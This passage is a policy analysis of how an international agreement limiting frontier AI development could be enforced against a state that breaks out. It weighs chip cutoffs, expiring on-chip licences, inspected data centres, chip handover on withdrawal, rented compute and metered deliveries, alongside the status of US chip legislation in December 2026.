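Gan models this race with two rivals that have paused AI development. The follower, six months behind, secretly resumes. The leader keeps its lead only if detecting the violation and carrying out a response take less time than the follower needs to catch up, or if the pause ends first. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year, and 5.7 months if it resumes after two, because both sides' computing power keeps growing while their models don't improve. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

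In Gan's model, the leader responds by restarting its own development, which in the example it can do immediately. A chip cutoff would be much slower. On the measure most favourable to the cutoff, a state takes about eight months to lose half its computing relative to rivals who are still buying chips. That would leave less than four months for detection at the start of the pause, about two weeks a year into it, and none after two years. Even this overstates how well the cutoff would work, since a follower whose relative computing had halved could still be catching up with a leader that had stopped.

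A freeze on chip production would presumably slow a breakout, because growing computing power drives it. But a freeze would also reduce the force of a chip cutoff from about 82 per cent to 30, so members can't get both a slow breakout and a quick punishment from the same limit on chips.

Deterrence in Gan's model requires little detection. With the payoffs Gan chose, a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to make a state indifferent between cheating and complying. At that detection rate, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. That may be acceptable in an ordinary arms race, but it is alarming if one success could kill everyone. The model ignores discounting within each round of decisions, and Gan acknowledges that including it would raise the amount of monitoring needed.

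The model's numbers are illustrative. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. He also assumes that being overtaken is itself a disaster for the leader. In his example, the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, so the follower's breakout would not have been decisive if arriving first were all that mattered.

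### How the draft answers the problem

Scher and colleagues respond to the worry about short breakout times by arguing that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules should be enough to stop a rogue state, even if its data centres remain. Their plan relies much more on stopping a forbidden project than on punishing the state afterwards.

Consolidating chips into declared sites makes them easier to watch and to disable. Scher and colleagues hope that a state that expects others to disable its chips won't try to break the agreement, an effect they call deterrence by denial. In an emergency, members could resort to sabotage, chip seizures or military strikes without first imposing sanctions. In an August 2025 talk, Scher (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*) described destroying AI infrastructure as a last resort.

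Scher and colleagues' plan uses export controls mainly to keep states outside the agreement from getting the chips for a large training run, rather than as punishment. The delay hardly matters for an outsider with few chips, because it has no large stock to fall back on, but the delay is a problem with members, which legally hold large stocks.

The draft has two provisions for members' chip stocks. The council could limit yearly chip production, partly to prevent stockpiling that would shorten the time a state needs to build superintelligence after leaving. A state that wanted to leave would also have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) bases its discussion of notice periods on construction times. The fastest big data centre so far took around four months to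 build, and the fastest planned gigawatt data centre will take 12. Four months' notice would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. But construction time is a poor guide to the danger from a departing member that already has its data centres, so the handover matters more than the notice. If the coalition only stopped deliveries when the state gave notice, about 91 per cent of the chips would still be working when it left.

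A state that intends to build superintelligence will probably refuse to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their remaining answer is force, which is plausible against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, the two states with the most chips. Neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres over a training run unless it believes the run threatens its survival.

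They do think it would threaten everyone's survival, including the violator's. Scher contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A government that shared this view would see no gain in breaking out and would need no punishment to deter it. Sanctions and strikes are meant to deter governments that disagree, but those governments are also the most likely to think superintelligence is worth more than any number of lost chips.

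Breakout may take longer than the training-run arithmetic suggests. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they think training runs of that size are not dangerous with current methods, and they say nobody knows how large a dangerous run would be. Building superintelligence might take many runs and a year or more of research. That would give the other members time to act, though probably not enough for a cutoff alone to greatly reduce a large stock of chips.

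### What "short-term" means

The notes on If Anyone Builds It say that chip sales have a "relatively short-term effect," and Scher and colleagues repeat the claim in their later draft. This seems to conflict with a long lag before a cutoff takes effect. If the claim were true in every sense, a cutoff would work quickly and the breakout problem would be much smaller.

Part of the explanation is that the notes compare chips with chipmaking equipment, which has a longer effect. The claim also depends on how a chip's life is defined. The later draft links it to Epoch AI's data on frontier lifespan, and by that measure a few years is right. But a chip too old for the leading models of 2029 can still help break a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

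The claim therefore holds for a race with rivals but not for a forbidden run of a fixed size. It would be a mistake to treat it as reassurance about breakout, for instance by approving large sales to a doubtful member on the grounds that the chips will soon be obsolete.

### Why a slow cutoff can still deter

A government that breaks an agreement for economic reasons would feel a cutoff sooner than the life of its chips suggests, because it would immediately lose the chips it had planned to buy. If its stock of chips had been growing 2.5 times a year and 9 per cent of them fail each year, it would have 22 per cent less computing power than planned after three months and 64 per cent less after a year. If the agreement had frozen its stock, the shortfall after three months would be only about 2 per cent.

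Investors would react even earlier. The share price of a company that depends on AI reflects profits expected over many years, so a believable cutoff could lower it the day it was announced. New data centres would lose their financing if there were no chips to fill them. However, owners of existing chips might profit from a shortage, and would have less reason to press their government for a settlement than companies that need to rent chips. A government that pays for its own forbidden project may also care little about share prices.

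Rising demand for inference adds to the pressure. If a country's use of AI services doubled in the year after a cutoff, a stock that had lost 9 per cent of its chips could meet less than half of demand, even if it had met all of it before the cutoff. A forbidden run would then take computing away from the country's companies, hospitals and armed forces for as long as it lasted.

Chatham House doubts that chip controls achieve much, because smuggling supplies some chips and better algorithms do more with the rest. Smuggling weakens a punishment just as it weakens any other restriction. Better algorithms are a strong objection to controls meant to hold back China's AI, which is Chatham House's subject, but they matter less for punishment. A government deciding whether to comply would still be worse off without new chips, because the same algorithms would do more on new chips than on old ones.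 The exception is a method that the government would have found only because chips were scarce.

Chatham House also recommends combining controls on hardware with limits on training and on access to models and rented computing, since a country would find it harder to evade all of them at once. Other sanctions in such a combination could cause losses early, while the cutoff takes effect more slowly.

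A slow penalty has the advantage of leaving time to bargain. A state that loses access to new chips can recover most of its position by returning to compliance within a few months, and it loses more the longer it refuses. A state hit by air strikes has no such choice. A slow penalty also does less damage when the accusers are wrong. *Test-then-Punish* includes this risk, because its statistical tests will sometimes lead to the punishment of a player who has cooperated throughout. If the members stopped deliveries on weak evidence and found after a month that they had been mistaken, the accused state would have about 8 per cent less computing than planned and could soon make that up.

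Bargaining helps most when the state can still undo the violation. It can readmit inspectors, declare hidden chips or stop a training run partway through, but it can't convincingly give up a model it has finished training, because nobody can verify that it has deleted every copy. A cutoff is therefore better suited to slow violations, such as blocking inspections or gradually exceeding a chip quota, because the state's gain from these builds up over years, as does its loss from the cutoff.

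## Ways to make a cutoff reach chips already delivered

A cutoff would take effect much sooner if it also ended the use of chips that a state already had. Some proposals would change the chips so that they stop working without continued permission. Others would change where chips are kept, who controls them or how many a state can build up. Nearly all of these measures would have to be in place before the violation.

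### Licences that run out

A supplier that can put an on-chip licence in its accelerators can stop renewing licences as well as withhold new deliveries. The installed chips will then halt when their last licences run out. Researchers call the usual design offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without an internet connection.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a way to make chips stop working unless they receive new licences. A regulator issues each licence as a small file that names one chip, has its own licence number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that time a chip's operations. The regulator signs the file cryptographically so that the chip can verify it. When the chip starts up, it checks its memory for a valid licence that it has not used before. It then counts its clock cycles and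 halts when the allowance runs out, unless it finds another licence. For a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a 30-day licence would allow about 3.9 × 10^15 cycles.

Other designs would count operations or memory transfers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a chip that slows down instead of stopping when its licence expires, which might keep some essential services running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licences. The issuer could approve renewals automatically in normal times and deliver them over a network or on physical media, so even a data centre with no outside connection could renew.

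The length of the licence then determines the lag. If licences last T days and renewals are spread evenly, the average chip has T/2 days left when renewals stop. A million linked H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP a day, so they could still perform

3.5 × 10^25 × T / 2

With 90-day licences, a stock this large could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP before the licences expired, enough for three training runs the size of Grok 4's. With 30-day licences it could complete about one such run, and with seven-day licences about a quarter of one. Licences would have to last less than a month to stop a run of that size. Even one-day licences would not stop a run at the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because the chips could complete 17 of those in a day.

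Short licences make lawful users more vulnerable to mistakes. If the issuer's system broke down for a week, every chip on a seven-day licence would stop. Under the firmware design, a chip could store several licences to prevent needless interruptions, but each extra licence lengthens the lag by its full term.

Someone must also have the power to withhold approval. Scher and colleagues mention a system in which new chips would need approval from several parties to keep operating. If five governments all had to approve, any one of them could stop a country's chips over an unrelated quarrel. If only three of the five had to approve, a violator among them could keep its chips running with the support of two allies.

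### Putting licences on chips

Chips without a licence mechanism would keep running after a cutoff, so it matters a lot whether anyone can add one to chips already sold. The published estimates differ mainly because they assume different levels of security.

| Approach | Old chips? | Estimated time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update, with weak protection against tampering | Yes | Within a year | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
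| Secure module fitted beside the chip | Yes | Under two years to design and test, then installation | Scher and Thiergart |
| Well-secured mechanism, retrofitted | Yes | Two to five years to develop, then one or two to fit | If Anyone Builds It |
| Well-secured mechanism in new chips | No | Two to five years to develop, then about four to produce | If Anyone Builds It |

The estimate in the second row comes from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) and is for one version of a secure processor that supervises an AI chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such processors to need several years of research. The two estimates could both be right if the simplest version comes first, but neither team had built such a processor.

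The last two rows come from the notes on If Anyone Builds It, which take most of their figures from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues. The figures assume an opponent that has a government's resources and would suffer badly if caught. If the steps are done one after another, secure licences would reach old chips after three to seven years and new ones after six to nine. Retrofitting old chips is faster only if governments already know where they are. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no significant progress since the Aarne report.

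Intel's On Demand service is a commercial precedent for part of the idea. It uses firmware to activate features on customers' existing Xeon server processors. But activating an extra feature is much less intrusive than stopping the whole chip, and Intel's customers have no reason to treat the company as an adversary.

A switch built into the silicon would be harder to add later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design by the researcher James Petrie that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block acts as a dead man's switch, shutting down a piece of essential logic unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie warns that hardware usually takes years to design and make, and that new accelerators take even longer to displace old ones.

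Suppose every new chip needed a licence to run from today, and a state already held a million H100-equivalents without one. If its total computing grew 2.5 times a year and 9 per cent of chips failed each year, the unlicensed chips would make up 5 per cent of the total after three years. The licence issuer could switch off the other 95 per cent. But about three-quarters of the old chips would still work. If linked, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in less than three weeks.

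Updating old chips requires their owners' cooperation, so the best time to ask for it is when a state joins the agreement and wants more chips. Suppliers could make new deliveries conditional on the update. Owners may still resist the update or defeat the controls it adds.

### Declared sites under inspection

Inspectors can check chips that are already installed without waiting for new hardware. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access to the data centres, whereas on-chip methods probably need better security first.

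The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore relies on gathering chips where inspectors can watch them. Each member would have to move all its covered clusters into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. A covered cluster is a set of chips that share a site, have fast connections or work together on the same jobs, and that have a total capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would count, but two would not.

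The limit of 16 H100s makes a forbidden run slow, and it spares hobbyists because very few individuals own that many. Sixteen H100s would still reach 10^22 FLOP, the size at which a run must be reported, in about a week. A lower limit would make hidden clusters slower but harder to find, and Scher and colleagues think the limit might eventually have to fall to eight.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Monitoring would be continuous and could involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

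Inspections would mainly speed up detection, because an inspector on site might notice a forbidden run within hours. The drafts also require the owner to switch off any group of chips if inspectors can't establish what it is doing, and inspectors then check that it stays off. The earlier treaty text on If Anyone Builds It contains this rule too. The November 2025 draft adds the possibility that the coalition's executive council could deactivate chips remotely, but the United States or China could presumably veto the deactivation of its own chips.

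A government that has decided to break out can expel the inspectors, turn the power back on and begin a forbidden run at once. The expulsion would be an obvious warning, and other governments would know where the chips were, but a cutoff of deliveries would take effect no faster than before. If the owner also had to remove the network cables and power supplies, the government would have to put them back before starting a run, which would give inspectors more time.

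Slower network connections would have a similar effect while letting the chips keep answering users' requests. This works less well than it used to. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 research from Google DeepMind in which large-scale training achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

A state might refuse inspection to protect military or commercial secrets. At sensitive sites, the draft would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This would reassure the host but probably give the other members less confidence. Gathering chips also makes them easier to attack, so a government that fears war might prefer to spread them out.

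### Handing over chips on withdrawal

The treaty text on the If Anyone Builds It website already contains the 12 months' notice and the handover of chips found in the later draft. A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, but it must first help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either permanently disable its clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them out of its territory, to be held under control that the treaty's agency approves. Scher and colleagues give that approval power to the executive council.

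A year's notice of withdrawal is not unusual. The Outer Space Treaty also requires a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. However, Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find earlier withdrawal clauses with a similar handover.

The article might work for a state that finds the agreement too expensive and has no interest in superintelligence. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a state with a million of them would give up $31 billion worth of hardware. In return it would be less likely to face sabotage or air strikes, which both drafts permit against a former member that appears to be working on superintelligence.

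A state already in breach would probably not give notice that it was leaving, because notice would start the procedure for taking away the chips it needs. If other members caught it, it might surrender some chips to avoid an attack, but that threat would exist without the article. The article would still settle in advance that a departing state has no right to keep its clusters, so members would not have to negotiate that point during a crisis.

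The timing of the handover within the 12 months also matters. If a state with a million linked H100s handed them over in equal monthly batches, it would still have half of them after six months, enough to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Requiring the handover in the first few weeks would be safer, because the state would then spend the rest of the notice period without its chips.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. Neither would then depend on the other's promise to hand over chips or on a vote of the executive council. But each would have to trust the other not to use the switch in a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan. Members could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy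 the chips if their owner withdrew.

### Renting instead of selling

If a state rents its computing from data centres abroad, the lag almost disappears. The provider can close the account without anyone entering the state's territory, and the chips' age and failure rate don't affect how quickly the penalty works.

ChinaTalk estimates that about a million of China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents were rented abroad at the end of 2025. If providers had ended all of that access at once, China would have lost 36 per cent of its computing. If China had kept the rented chips but received no new ones of any kind, failures at 9 per cent a year would have taken nearly five years to remove as much. The estimate for rented computing is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its range, 600,000 H100-equivalents, would be a large immediate loss.

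*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and promoting remote access instead, because a few large data centres are easier to track than many small owners. The same policy would also make a later cutoff take effect sooner.

The US government has begun to regulate this kind of access. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's new rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November and covers some uses of chips as well as shipments. A data centre operator may need a licence to start using chips already on its premises to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China.

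The rule therefore reaches some chips after delivery, unlike an ordinary ban on sales. It is less clear whether the rule would end rentals that had already begun. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access that could seriously endanger American security or foreign policy.

Renting makes a cutoff effective only if it replaces purchases before the violation, because a state that already owns a million chips can keep using them. The country hosting the data centre must also be willing to enforce the penalty, although its companies would lose a paying customer. Even then, the tenant keeps anything it has already downloaded, including a finished model.

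Governments have good reasons to want their own chips, since a foreign owner might inspect their data, raise the rent or disconnect them over an unrelated dispute. Renting seems plausible for companies and for states with small AI industries, but the American and Chinese armed forces are very unlikely to run secret work on machines that the other side can switch off. A compute agreement would need something other than renting for the United States and China, its two most important members.

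### Metered deliveries and declared stocks

When a state insists on owning its chips, suppliers can still limit how many spares it holds when a cutoff begins. They could deliver small, regular batches, sized to what the state can install and what it needs to replace failed chips.

Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents in use and normally receives 600,000 a year. If the whole year's supply arrived in one shipment and a cutoff followed the next day, the state would have 600,000 unused chips, enough to replace every failure for more than six and a half years at a 9 per cent annual failure rate. If it instead received 50,000 a month and installed each batch before the next arrived, its unused chips would cover failures for at most about seven months.

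Metering prevents buyers from stockpiling chips before a cutoff, as Chinese buyers did before several of the American chip controls. It doesn't affect the million chips already running, whose number would fall at the usual rate after a cutoff. A stricter version would supply a new chip only in exchange for a broken one. The draft agreement contains part of what this would require, because a broken chip stays on a member's register until inspectors certify its destruction.

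Metering requires a reliable count. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of chip production and sales, along with chain-of-custody records showing who has each chip, where it has moved and what its owner says it is for. These records are meant partly to detect stockpiles. The registry would be most reliable for new chips, since factories can record them from the start, and least reliable for chips that were smuggled or sold years earlier.

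Buyers would object that a spare stock protects them from supply interruptions caused by earthquakes, wars and factory fires, as well as from punitive cutoffs. Declaring an inventory would also reveal to rivals how much computing a government has. If suppliers announced metering a year ahead, some buyers would probably spend the year stockpiling.

### The Chip Security Act and other measures in December 2026

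The US Chip Security Act comes closest to making any of this law, but it covers only chips' location and gives nobody the power to shut them down. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would have required location checks on AI chips before export, starting within 180 days of becoming law, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but reports differ on what it required. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) ("Chip Security Act passes US House committee, requiring Nvidia and AMD to prevent smuggling") says it did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and that their existing security practices could count toward compliance. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*,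 drawing on a press release from the House committee on China, says it required location verification. Both could be correct if the bill let companies verify locations without special technology in the chip.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by December the bill would have required either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. It was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The same package was to include the AI Overwatch Act, which has provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely.

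MIRI's *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart explains one way to check a chip's location. The chip exchanges signals with several servers and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,000 kilometres away. The method is accurate enough to distinguish many countries but not to find a building.

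Location checks help against smuggling, but they are of little use against a violator whose chips are in its own declared data centres. *The Closing Window* goes further and proposes that new chips work only if they can securely confirm their location. Such a chip would in effect have a licence tied to a place, and permission for that place could be withdrawn.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on installed chips |
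|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software | In use; Nvidia says it will require it of neoclouds outside the United States | Reports location, cannot stop a chip |
| US rule on computing for Chinese companies | In force since 19 November | Can block new rentals of chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Not yet law | Would help to locate exported chips |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Could restrict remote access |
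| Expiring licences and off-switches | Designs for AI chips | Would stop chips that had them |
| Inspected sites and handover on withdrawal | Draft agreements | Would work if the state cooperated |

### Why buyers might go elsewhere

The faster a supplier can shut down a chip, the more a cautious buyer will want to buy elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this a bigger obstacle to remote shutdown than the engineering, because many states would not accept a single point of geopolitical leverage. *How to Catch a GPU* analyses only technical feasibility, so a mechanism could pass its tests and still find no willing buyers. In 2025, China summoned Nvidia over the mere suspicion that the H20 could be shut down remotely, which suggests how some buyers would react.

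A rough calculation shows how much business a switch might cost. Suppose a buyer expects to use a chip for five years and thinks that, after the first year, there is a 10 per cent chance each year of losing it permanently to a shutdown. The expected period of use is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ ≈ 4.1 years

The chip is then worth about 18 per cent less to that buyer, so a rival chip with no switch could be about 18 per cent less productive and still be as good a buy at the same price. A government that feared losing its whole stock during a war would accept a much larger loss of productivity. As buyers moved to rival chips, a later cutoff would affect fewer of the chips they own.

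This drawback is greatest if the United States acts alone, because buyers can turn to Chinese chips. Under an agreement that included both countries, all the main suppliers could build in the same switch. A buyer could then avoid it only by making its own chips, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict sales of the equipment needed to do that.

States would probably accept a reversible switch more readily than a permanent one. If the members stopped renewing a state's licences and discovered a month later that they had accused it wrongly, they could issue new licences and the chips would start again. A permanent kill switch would destroy the state's whole stock over the same mistake. For a million H100s, that would mean losing about $31 billion in hardware and waiting months or years for replacements.
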